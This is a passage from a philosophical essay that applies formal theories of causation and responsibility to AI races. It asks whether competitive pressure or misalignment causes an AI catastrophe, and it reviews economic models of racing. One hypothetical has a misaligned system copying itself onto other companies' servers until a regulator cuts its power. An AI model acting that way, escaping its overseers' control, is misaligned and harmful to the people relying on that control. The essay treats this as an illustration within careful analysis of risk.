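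Halpern accepts that this verdict seems unreasonable and would block it by ranking situations by how normal they are. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, and that at most one can show that it is useful. By that standard, the modified definition does well in the second-laboratory case, where hardly anyone would deny that the deployed system did the damage. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that the deployment was a cause, because agreement with the common verdict is part of the reason for adopting the definition.

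### When both laboratories deploy

When both laboratories deploy (D = R and D2 = R), neither deployment passes the but-for test. Holding D2 fixed at its actual value doesn't help this time, because that value is 1. Neither deployment is therefore a cause by itself under the modified definition. Setting both to 0 prevents the catastrophe, and changing only one is not enough, so the pair is a cause and each deployment is part of that cause.

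Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each deployment is a cause, because these definitions let us suppose that the other did not happen. The choice of definition may matter little here. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his modified definition, and he sees some advantage in distinguishing factors that were each enough from factors that were needed together.

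Misalignment is again a but-for cause, and so is pressure, which now works through two routes, one through each laboratory. A definition that Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2001 gives a different result for pressure, because it tests one route at a time and holds everything off that route fixed. Testing the route through the first laboratory means holding the rival's deployment at 1, so removing the pressure does not change the outcome. The same is true of the route through the rival. Hitchcock's definition therefore does not count pressure as a cause, even though neither laboratory would have deployed without it. Halpern uses an example with this structure as an objection to the definition.

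### Degrees of responsibility

All these verdicts are yes or no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to grade them. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone by switching, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

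When both laboratories deploy, each deployment becomes decisive only if the other is removed. That is one change, so each deployment has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Pressure and misalignment are decisive without any change, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a formula fitted to the modified definition. They analyse team projects that fail because someone doesn't do an assigned task, as when a road upgrade misses its deadline. Their degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the smallest possible total of variables in the cause and variables held fixed. This formula gives the same results as the older one for simultaneous deployment, but different results for the second-laboratory case, because it also counts D2, which is held at its actual value.

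| Factor | Basic case | Second-laboratory case | Both deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misalignment (M) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First laboratory's deployment (D) | 1 | 1 (original formula) or 1/2 (newer formula) | 1/2 |
| Rival's deployment (D2) | Not in the model | 0 | 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern had already encountered this disagreement in the example of Suzy and Billy. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may suppose that Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, but 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable and must suppose he never threw.

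So the measure ranks the factors that both laboratories share above any single deployment, but it can't distinguish between the two shared factors, pressure and misalignment. If we leave out the intermediate variable D, the basic case reduces to C = R and M, and swapping R and M gives the same equation. Any measure that uses only the equation and the actual values must therefore give both factors the same number.

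Unlike Shapley values, the degrees also don't divide up a fixed total. They add up to 3 when both laboratories deploy. Each laboratory's degree shrinks as others join in, so a laboratory could lower its own degree by persuading more rivals to do the same harm. Five simultaneous deployers would get 1/5 each. With Critch's hundred companies, where any sixty were enough, forty others would have to stop before one company's choice mattered, so each gets 1/41.

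Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, admits that the measure is "naive" and suggests alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ or a formula that gives some variables more weight, but a factor that needs no changes would still score 1 under both. The original measure is more convincing as a guide to prevention than as a guide to guilt. Chockler and Halpern point out that a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree of responsibility for an outcome. By the same reasoning, removing a factor with a degree of 1 would by itself have prevented the catastrophe.

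### Degree of blame

Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened, including facts nobody knew. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame brings in beliefs. List the situations that the agent thought possible before acting, multiply the agent's degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and add up the results:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation × probability of that situation)

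Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

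Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its system and its rival's share a fatal misalignment, and an independent 50% chance that the rival will deploy at the same time. If the systems are aligned, there is no catastrophe and the laboratory's degree of responsibility is 0. If they are misaligned, it is 1/2 when the rival also deploys and 1 when the rival doesn't. The laboratory's degree of blame for deploying is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.075.

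That low figure comes from the laboratory's confidence, which may have been careless. If a test it skipped would have raised the 10% to 60%, its degree of blame is 0.45 when calculated from the beliefs it should have had. After a catastrophe in which both deployed, the facts are known and its degree of blame is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous to patients with high blood pressure. Citing Hart and Honoré, they note that different legal theories have used all three states of belief: what the agent believed, should have believed, and believed afterwards.

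The formula is for grading decisions, such as a board's decision to deploy, but it leaves out intentions and the other options available. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this with the example of President Truman. He was plainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a moral judgment of his decision would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

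### One variable or many

So far, pressure and misalignment have each been an endogenous variable. A modeller who makes pressure exogenous rules it out as a cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern suggests that the legal distinction between causes and mere conditions might be understood this way, with conditions as exogenous variables. Misalignment would then be a cause and pressure a condition, but only because the modeller chose to take pressure for granted. Another modeller could take misalignment for granted instead, which would make pressure the cause.

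Splitting a variable can also change degrees of responsibility. "Competition" may mean fear of a domestic rival, fear of a foreign one and pressure from investors. Suppose all three were present and any one alone would have made the laboratory deploy. Then D = R₁ or R₂ or R₃, and each kind of pressure is only part of a cause, with degree of responsibility 1/3, while misalignment's degree remains 1.

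The opposite ranking is just as easy to produce. If both laboratories deploy and each system has its own misalignment variable, then C = (D and M₁) or (D2 and M₂). Each misalignment has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since the other would have been enough, and pressure has a degree of 1. Both models might be accurate, but they rank the factors differently because each splits a different factor into two variables.

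Halpern and Hitchcock offer advice that narrows the choice of model:

- Include whatever distinguishes the rival explanations. To argue that A's bullet killed someone and B's did not, a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from A's side, so the model needs a variable for the side.
- Give variables enough values. If a hard push opens a stuck door but any push sets off the alarm, a variable for the push needs three values.
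- Do not use logically related variables. Saying "hello" loudly entails saying "hello", so no intervention could produce the loud greeting without the greeting.
- Check what the values presuppose. Being born is not a cause of dying just before one's eightieth birthday if the alternative is living on, since both require having been born.
- Use separate variables for separate times when events influence each other.

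The point about presupposition rules out the birth of the chief executive's grandmother as a cause, though it passed the but-for test. D = 0 means that the laboratory holds its system back, so D has a value only if the laboratory exists. If the laboratory wouldn't have existed without her, D has no value in the situation where she was never born, and a model that contains D can't count her birth as a cause.

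The advice about time matters for races because the definitions, as Halpern and his colleagues usually state them, apply only to models without loops. If the pressure on each laboratory depends on what the other does, the equations are circular. Giving each variable a date removes the loop. For example, one laboratory's announcement in May affects its rival's decision in June, which affects the first laboratory's decision in July.

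### Can a modeller get any verdict?

Adding a single variable to the model can change which deployments count as causes. In the simultaneous deployment case, we can add a variable B for "the rival alone deployed", with B = D2 and not D, and rewrite the last equation as C = M and (D or B). The model still predicts the same outcome for every combination of deployments. But B is actually 0, and if we hold it there, removing the first laboratory's deployment prevents the catastrophe, so that deployment is now a cause. The rival's deployment isn't even part of one, although the two laboratories did the same thing at the same time.

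Halpern works through this construction with lightning and a dropped match, either of which would have burned down a forest, and calls the result a feature. He argues that a modeller who includes B is interested in how the fire came about, but only in whether it was due to the lightning. This argument favours the rival laboratory, but the first laboratory could reply by citing the advice against logically related variables. If B just means that D2 is 1 and D is 0, then B can't stay at 0 when the rival deploys and the first laboratory does not. The model is legitimate only if B stands for a separate physical event, such as the rival's system taking control of something.

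Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that under the 2005 definition, adding variables to a model can switch its verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" without end, even when every added variable preserves the relations among the old ones. Adding variables may therefore never produce a model that is adequate in the sense Halpern and Hitchcock suggest, where further variables no longer change the verdict. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, the verdict can change from "cause" to "not a cause" but never back.

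Halpern and Hitchcock worry that modellers may have "too much flexibility" once they can also decide what is normal. They reply that modellers must defend their choices and that others can criticise those choices. Halpern even counts dependence on the model as a strength, because it focuses disputes about causes on which model better represents the world.

That answer is good when the models make different predictions, such as whether the rival would have deployed, because evidence can help resolve the disagreement. It is much weaker when the models differ only in whether they treat the race as background or split competition into three variables. Two people could then agree about the result of every possible intervention and still rank pressure and misalignment differently.

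## Whether racing makes AI systems misaligned, and whether causation carries along the chain

Competitive pressure can lead to an AI catastrophe by two routes. On the release route, a laboratory already has a misaligned system, and pressure makes it deploy that system despite, for example, a worrying test result. On the haste route, pressure makes a laboratory cut the safety work that would have aligned the system. A laboratory that moved its alignment researchers to product work a year before launch may be on this route, because the system might otherwise have ended up with different goals.

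The basic case contains only the release route. The haste case contains both routes, with D = R and M = (R or H), where H means that alignment would have failed even without haste.

One argument for treating racing as the root cause is that racing caused the misalignment through haste, and the misalignment caused the catastrophe. This argument assumes that a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect, and that the earliest cause in a chain matters most. The second assumption does not follow from the first.

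### Is a cause of a cause a cause?

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "mother of" is not. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive either, but Lewis wanted causation to be. He therefore counted one event as a cause of another if they are linked by a chain of events in which each depends on the one before.

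Lewis uses the chains to deal with preemption. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, illustrates this with a trainee assassin who shoots his victim while a supervisor stands by in case he loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have fired if he hadn't. But it does depend on the bullet in mid-air, because if the bullet had vanished, the victim would have lived. The trainee had already shot, so the supervisor would still have held her fire. The bullet in turn depends on the shot, so the shot is a cause of the death.

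The same method works in the second-laboratory case. Let B mean that the first laboratory's system is running after its launch. Then B = D, and C = (M and (B or D2)). B depends on the deployment. C depends on B, because if we set B to 0 while keeping D at 1, the rival still does nothing and there is no catastrophe. The deployment is therefore a cause of the catastrophe, although it fails the but-for test.

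Michael McDermott published a well-known counterexample in 1995 to the claim that causation carries along a chain. A right-handed terrorist is about to set off a bomb when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left hand and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, which caused the explosion, but hardly anyone would say that the bite caused the explosion. The press can be represented by a variable with the value 0 (no press), 1 (right hand) or 2 (left hand). The bite changed the value from 1 to 2, but only 0 would have prevented the explosion.

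Hitchcock takes another counterexample from a draft by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but the boulder did not save his life. The boulder threatened him but also made him duck, and these two effects on his survival cancelled out.

Anyone who defends transitivity against these examples has to explain why people would miss that the boulder saved the hiker, even though the story spells out every link, yet easily see that the trainee killed his victim, even though the chain requires them to imagine a bullet vanishing. Hitchcock can explain the trainee's case without a chain, by holding the supervisor's inaction fixed, just as the Halpern–Pearl definitions hold the rival laboratory's inaction fixed.

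### A race that prevents a catastrophe

The boulder example has an AI version. Racing leads a laboratory to deploy a misaligned system. A regulator notices the system copying itself onto other companies' servers and cuts its power in time. Let K mean that the regulator shuts the system down, and S that the world avoids a catastrophe:

K = R; S = (not R) or K

The variables R (racing), K (the shutdown) and S (the world's survival) are all 1. Racing caused the shutdown, and the shutdown prevented a catastrophe, so if causation were transitive, racing would be a cause of the world's survival. But if R were 0, S would still be 1, because without the race there would have been nothing to shut down.

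The verdict would change if there were a second danger. Suppose a military laboratory outside the race was about to release its own misaligned system, and the regulator, alarmed by the first system, found and stopped this one too. Racing would then have helped to save the world, because without it nobody would have looked. Hitchcock makes the same allowance for a hiker who ducks to avoid a boulder. If a hidden boulder launcher would otherwise have hit him, the boulder that made him duck did save him. People who hope that a small AI accident will bring regulation in time need a second danger like this, since otherwise the accident protects them only from the danger it created.

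### Replies on behalf of transitivity

L. A. Paul defended transitivity by distinguishing between aspects of the event in the middle of the chain. On her account, as Hitchcock describes it, the dog bite made the button press left-handed, while the explosion depended on there being a press at all. Because the two links involve different aspects of the press, they don't form a chain, and the example is not a counterexample to transitivity.

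Hitchcock accepts that we could reform causal language in this way but sees no need to, because he can explain preemption without transitivity and because the boulder case has a different structure. *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation* adds that aspects would have to be highly disjunctive, like "pressed with one hand or the other", and that disjunctive conditions tend to weaken causal connections.

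Paul's distinction is still useful for AI. If alignment was going to fail anyway, racing may have determined which unintended goal the system acquired, while the catastrophe depended only on the system having some unintended goal. Racing would then have caused one aspect of the misalignment, but not the aspect that caused the catastrophe.

Hall replied by distinguishing two kinds of causation, dependence and production, and claiming transitivity only for production. Roughly, one event produces another when a process connects them, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Hall thought transitivity conflicts with letting absences count as causes. Halpern and Pearl answer in *Causes and Explanations* that transitivity is a problem for their definition whether or not absences count. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, report that Hall at first kept transitivity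 by denying that dependence is always enough for causation, but later gave up that view.

Production would be a poor basis for the root-cause argument anyway. On the haste route, racing leads to misalignment because safety work is left undone, and it is hard to see how missing work could produce anything the way a rock produces a broken window.

### Halpern's conditions and the haste case

According to Beckers and Vennekens, almost everyone except Lewis now rejects the claim that causation is always transitive. But people often reason along causal chains, and they are usually right. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives conditions under which this reasoning is valid for but-for causes.

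Suppose that X₁ is a but-for cause of X₂, and X₂ is a but-for cause of X₃. Then X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ if there are alternative values for which both of these hold:

- Changing X₁ to its alternative value would change X₂ to its alternative value.
- Making both changes together would change X₃.

The dog bite does not count as a cause of the explosion because, without it, the bomber would press the button with his right hand instead of his left, and the bomb would still explode. The boulder does not count as a cause of the hiker's survival because the hiker also survives if there is neither a boulder nor a duck.

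Halpern also gives a second pair of conditions that are sufficient by themselves. Each possible value of X₂ must be achievable by changing X₁, and X₂ must lie on every causal path from X₁ to X₃. The dog bite fails the first condition because the terrorist would press the button whether or not the dog bit him. The boulder fails the second because it threatens the hiker directly as well as making him duck.

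In the haste case, X₁ is pressure (R), X₂ is misalignment (M) and X₃ is the catastrophe (C). With H = 0, more time would have produced an aligned system, so setting R to 0 changes M to 0. C is 0 when R and M are both 0, so the inference from racing to catastrophe is safe. The second pair of conditions fails because pressure also acts through deployment, which bypasses M. But those conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and here the two routes work in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

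With H = 1, the root-cause argument fails at its first step. Setting R to 0 leaves M at 1, so pressure is not a but-for cause of the misalignment. Pressure could still count as a cause under the NESS test if skipping the safety work would have been enough by itself to make alignment fail. Pressure is a but-for cause of the catastrophe, but only because it led the laboratory to deploy.

So pressure contributes to the catastrophe whatever the value of H, and we can show this without assuming transitivity. H matters much more if we drop the crude assumption that a laboratory without rivals would never deploy. In the last row of this table, we assume that it would have deployed even without rivals, so D is always 1.

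| Question | H = 0 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the system have been misaligned without pressure? | No | Yes |
| Would the catastrophe have happened without pressure? | No | No |
| Would it have happened without pressure if the laboratory would have deployed anyway? | No | Yes |

If alignment was going to fail and the laboratory was going to deploy, removing the race would have changed nothing.

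### Coming first in the chain

Even when racing caused the misalignment, it is not more important just because it came first. Racing has causes of its own, such as the profits a leading laboratory expects and the discoveries that made the technology possible. If the earliest link were always the root cause, these would replace racing, and their own causes would replace them. With H = 1, the technical difficulty of alignment also existed before the race, so by the same rule it would rank ahead of racing.

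Some philosophers think that causation gets weaker along a chain, which would favour the later links. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock describe a chain in which a lit match ignites rum on a ship, the ship burns, an insurer loses a lot of money, and one of its executives kills himself. They rate the insurer's loss as more of a cause of the suicide than the match is. The loss could lead to the suicide with only an unstable executive, whereas the match also needed rum and other flammable material.

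By that reasoning, misalignment might rank above racing on the haste route because it is nearer to the catastrophe. The ranking depends on how many unusual conditions each link needs, though, rather than on its position, so if haste reliably produced misaligned systems, being further away would lower racing's rank only slightly.

An early cause may be a better target for prevention, since fixing the misalignment in one system would leave the race in place for the next one. This matters when choosing a remedy, but it doesn't help determine which factor was the cause.

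### What models of AI races assume and derive

Researchers have used formal models to study whether competitive pressure would lead developers to cut safety work at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early and influential example, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs, which are in effect 1 if a team wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind losing and has no reason to cut corners, but if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

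Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, better information can also increase it.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a different set-up, in which each of N players chooses how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. A player whose technology has strength x wins with probability xᵅ divided by the sum of all the players' xᵅ, so when α is large, a small lead is nearly decisive. A catastrophe is worth −1, losing safely 0, and winning π.

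In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all players choose the same level of freedom. The risk depends only on the highest level any player chooses, so a player below that level can raise its own and improve its chances of winning without adding to the risk. The player who most wants to win therefore sets the level for everyone, including players who would have preferred more caution. If α is large enough, all players abandon restraint completely, however small the prize.

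Polborn also works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to freedom. In its safest equilibrium, unless the technology's maximum risk is lower, the probability of catastrophe is:

1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) / (απ)])

The table applies this formula to a prize worth a tenth as much as the catastrophe costs (π = 0.1).

| Number of players | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
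|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two players are the worst case, because with more rivals a little extra strength is less likely to win the contest, while the catastrophe would be just as bad for the player who caused it. But even ten players run a risk that a single developer would avoid. Everyone being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium, because one player's caution does not help if the others have none.

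A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at a wide range of cognitive work. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. The two results are compatible because restraint uses no resources directly in the 2025 model, while safety does in the newer one. Together they show that more competition can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many resources safety requires and how firms win.

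Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

All three models assume that speed conflicts with safety. They can be used to derive how much safety rivals would give up, but not to show that hurried alignment work gives systems worse goals. They also differ in where the danger comes from. Polborn's variable measures what a system is allowed to do by itself, which is close to the release route. In the 2026 model, firms take resources away from safety, which is closer to the haste route.

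### Whether haste itself produces misalignment

Direct evidence for the haste route would have to come from comparing similar systems built with different amounts of time or safety work, and measuring how often each pursued goals its developers would reject. Much of the case for this route is instead about resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave the world less time to work on alignment, divert money and staff from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. It also warns that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints on their systems. Looser restraints could make a catastrophe more likely even if the systems' goals stayed the same.

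*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This is mainly evidence for the release route, because a test can find a fault but does not create it. A rushed test belongs to the haste route only if a slower one would have led the developers to retrain the system. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra closed the release route for that model but did not by itself change the model's goals.

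Competition can also increase safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so firms that compete for customers have good reason to prevent many ordinary accidents, but it argues that they still neglect research on catastrophic risks. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its own safety work. This matters for the haste route because the supplier trains the model and has the most influence over its goals.

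How much haste matters also depends on how hard alignment is. It matters most when alignment is difficult but achievable, because another year of work could turn failure into success. If alignment is easy, even a hurried laboratory will probably succeed. If it is far beyond anyone's ability, a careful laboratory will fail too, which is the case of H = 1.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds this dependence into a model that treats the danger as misalignment. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. The 75% is an illustrative input, not an estimate, and comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,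 a forecasting group.

Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. At the assumed rate of learning, a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36% of what it would have been. But slower development also means that dangerous systems are in use for longer. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong that exposure. Gan chose the rate of learning to fit another figure from the same scenario, so the large benefit of delay partly reflects that choice.

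*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster.

### Splitting the effect between the two routes

Some invented probabilities show how the two routes combine. Suppose that pressure raises the chance of deployment from 0.2 to 0.9 and the chance of misalignment from 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose also that, at each level of pressure, deployment and misalignment are independent, and that catastrophe follows whenever both occur. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 without pressure and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with it. The increase of 0.39 has three parts:

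| Part of the increase | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Through deployment alone | (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Through misalignment alone | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) | 0.04 |
| Through both together | (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.3) | 0.14 |

The last part covers systems that would have been neither misaligned nor deployed without the race. It belongs to both routes, and assigning all of it to either one is arbitrary.

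The haste route's figure of 0.04 is small because it applies to a laboratory that rarely deploys. Protecting the safety work while the race continues would lower the risk from 0.45 to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, a reduction of 0.18. Removing only the pressure to deploy would lower it to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, a reduction of 0.35. The two reductions add up to more than 0.39 because each includes the 0.14 that arises only when both routes operate.

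These proportions depend on how hard alignment is. If the chance of misalignment were 0.95 without pressure and 0.97 with it, the risk would rise from 0.19 to 0.873, and deployment alone would account for about 97% of the increase. Racing would be very dangerous in that world, but rarely because it made a system misaligned.

The first set of figures also suggests how often, after a catastrophe, haste would be to blame for the misalignment. Half of the systems built under pressure are misaligned. If haste never turns a failure into a success, 60% of those would have been misaligned even without it. Investigators who knew only that the laboratory had raced and that its system was misaligned should therefore put the chance that more time would have produced an aligned system at 40%.

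## Whether competitive pressure can be a cause under interventionism

Lowering the real pressure on a laboratory while leaving everything else alone is much harder than setting R to 0 in an equation. This difficulty matters for interventionism, the theory of causation associated mainly with the philosopher James Woodward. In the theory's simplest form, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

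### What counts as an intervention

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward gives four conditions that a change, I, must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- M1: I alone determines the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
- M2: I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
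- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y.

M2 rules out placebo effects, where a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover faster because they expect it to work. M3 rules out cases where the doctor gives the drug only to patients who were already getting better.

Interventionism doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although any real process that moved the moon would probably disturb the tides in other ways too. Woodward counts the intervention as possible because we can use Newtonian physics to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. Racing could therefore be a cause of the catastrophe even if no government could remove only the race. But anyone who claims that it was a cause needs a reliable basis for saying what would have happened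 without the race. The models of AI races are much less reliable than Newtonian physics, and they give conflicting answers about whether adding firms raises the risk.

Woodward also distinguishes total causes from contributing causes, which affect the outcome along a particular route. Suppose that pressure raises the chance of deployment from 0.4 to 0.8, but competition for customers also makes firms more careful, which lowers the chance of misalignment from 0.5 to 0.25. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2 with or without pressure, so pressure is not a total cause. It is still a contributing cause along both routes, because it would change the risk if we held either deployment or misalignment fixed.

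### Three ways of lowering the pressure

Governments could reduce the number of frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced systems, by encouraging mergers or limiting licences. A laboratory with one rival might hurry less than one with four, but there would also be fewer laboratories that could release a catastrophic system. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With two laboratories it is 19%, even if both hurry as much as before. Merged laboratories might also pool their alignment researchers, which would affect misalignment directly. A fall in risk after the mergers would therefore not show that competitive pressure had been causing the risk.

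A binding agreement to slow down seems closer to an intervention on competitive pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down deliberately. But an agreement that forbids release acts on deployment rather than on pressure, since the directors may want to deploy as much as ever but be unable to.

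An agreement also gives alignment researchers more time, and its inspectors may find faults that nobody was looking for. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the slowdown would probably have to be international. If he is right that it would take many years, much of the benefit would come from the extra research, which the agreement would make possible even if companies felt just as hurried. M3 is a problem too, because governments might sign only after a frightening accident, which would itself make laboratories more careful.

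Penalties for unsafe release leave the rivalry between laboratories in place. Even a laboratory that feared its rivals as much as before would have a new reason to test its systems and spend more on alignment, so penalties affect both deployment and misalignment by a route other than competitive pressure. If compliance is expensive, small developers may also drop out, which changes the number of laboratories. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made a similar objection to the rules Amodei proposed in November 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot.

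A false report would be a cleaner intervention than any of these policies, because it would leave the law, the number of developers and the state of alignment research unchanged. Suppose such a report had convinced a laboratory's directors that their only serious rival was two years behind. If they would then have held the system back, and nobody else would have released one like it, competitive pressure was a cause of the catastrophe.

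The false report is what Woodward's entry calls a "soft" intervention, because it adds a new influence on the pressure without removing the old ones, such as impatient investors. But the change is clear enough for his theory, so there is good reason to count pressure on a single laboratory as a cause.

### Whether the race is separate from the laboratories' choices

Changing the whole race is harder to define, because the race consists of the laboratories' own choices. Each laboratory hurries because the others do. If "the race" just means that they are all rushing to deploy, it cannot cause them to rush, because the rushing would then be its own cause.

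Woodward discusses a similar problem in physics. The equations of general relativity link matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime. But describing the matter and energy already requires describing the geometry, so no intervention could change only the matter and energy and let the geometry change in response. He suggests that the link may be lawful without being causal.

Giving each decision a date solves part of the problem, as it did for the circular equations, because one laboratory's decision can then cause a rival's later one. But people who blame the race usually mean the whole pattern of decisions. Several philosophers have tried to explain how a general condition like this can be a cause when it consists of particular events.

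One answer is that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagines that a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it was more specific than necessary, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo concludes that the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause.

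A full list of every laboratory's decisions in the year before the catastrophe would include details that made no difference. If one board had met a week later, or another company had skipped a different test, there would still have been a race and probably still a catastrophe. Describing what happened as a race leaves out those details, just as calling something red instead of scarlet leaves out its exact shade.

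Christian List and Peter Menzies developed this idea into a test in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). On their account, a condition makes the difference to an outcome if the outcome would occur with the condition but not without it. If the outcome would still occur had the condition taken a slightly different form, then the general condition, rather than its exact form, makes the difference.

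Proportionality gives an awkward result in the second-laboratory case. The catastrophe depends on whether some laboratory deployed a misaligned system, but not on whether the first laboratory did, so proportionality excludes the only deployment that happened, as the but-for test did. I think proportionality works better as advice about which cause to cite than as a test of what the causes are.

It also supports misalignment as a cause as much as it supports racing, since the exact goal the system acquired may matter no more than the exact shade of red. And it answers only half of the objection. The race can cause the catastrophe because the two are separate, but we still can't say that the race caused the choices that make up the race.

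Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give the general condition a weaker role. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they describe a closed flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke it, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. They say that the temperature "programs for" the crack without itself breaking the glass. Similarly, a race among several laboratories might make it almost certain that one of them would release a dangerous system, even though the damage came from a particular board's decision.

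This lets us explain the catastrophe by the race, but it counts only the decisions as causes. Woodward's interventionism doesn't require that restriction. Cooling the water would save the flask, and that is enough to make the water's temperature a cause.

A structural explanation also explains why different people in the same situation make the same choice. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel considers a rabbit eaten by a fox. The rabbit died because it came too close to that fox, but also because there were many foxes. The second explanation is often more useful, since a rabbit that avoided one fox would probably have met another.

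Sally Haslanger applies the idea to society in *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016). She describes a couple who treat each other as equals until they have a baby. They cannot afford childcare, and women earn less than men where they live, so the woman gives up her job. Her reasons explain her decision, but the wage gap explains why those reasons were good and why other women in her position decide the same way.

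A chief executive's reasons might likewise explain one release, while the company's position explains why a replacement would probably have made the same decision. Mills (2026) describes that position in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. She writes that the leading laboratories will have to outpace competitors to profit from that spending.

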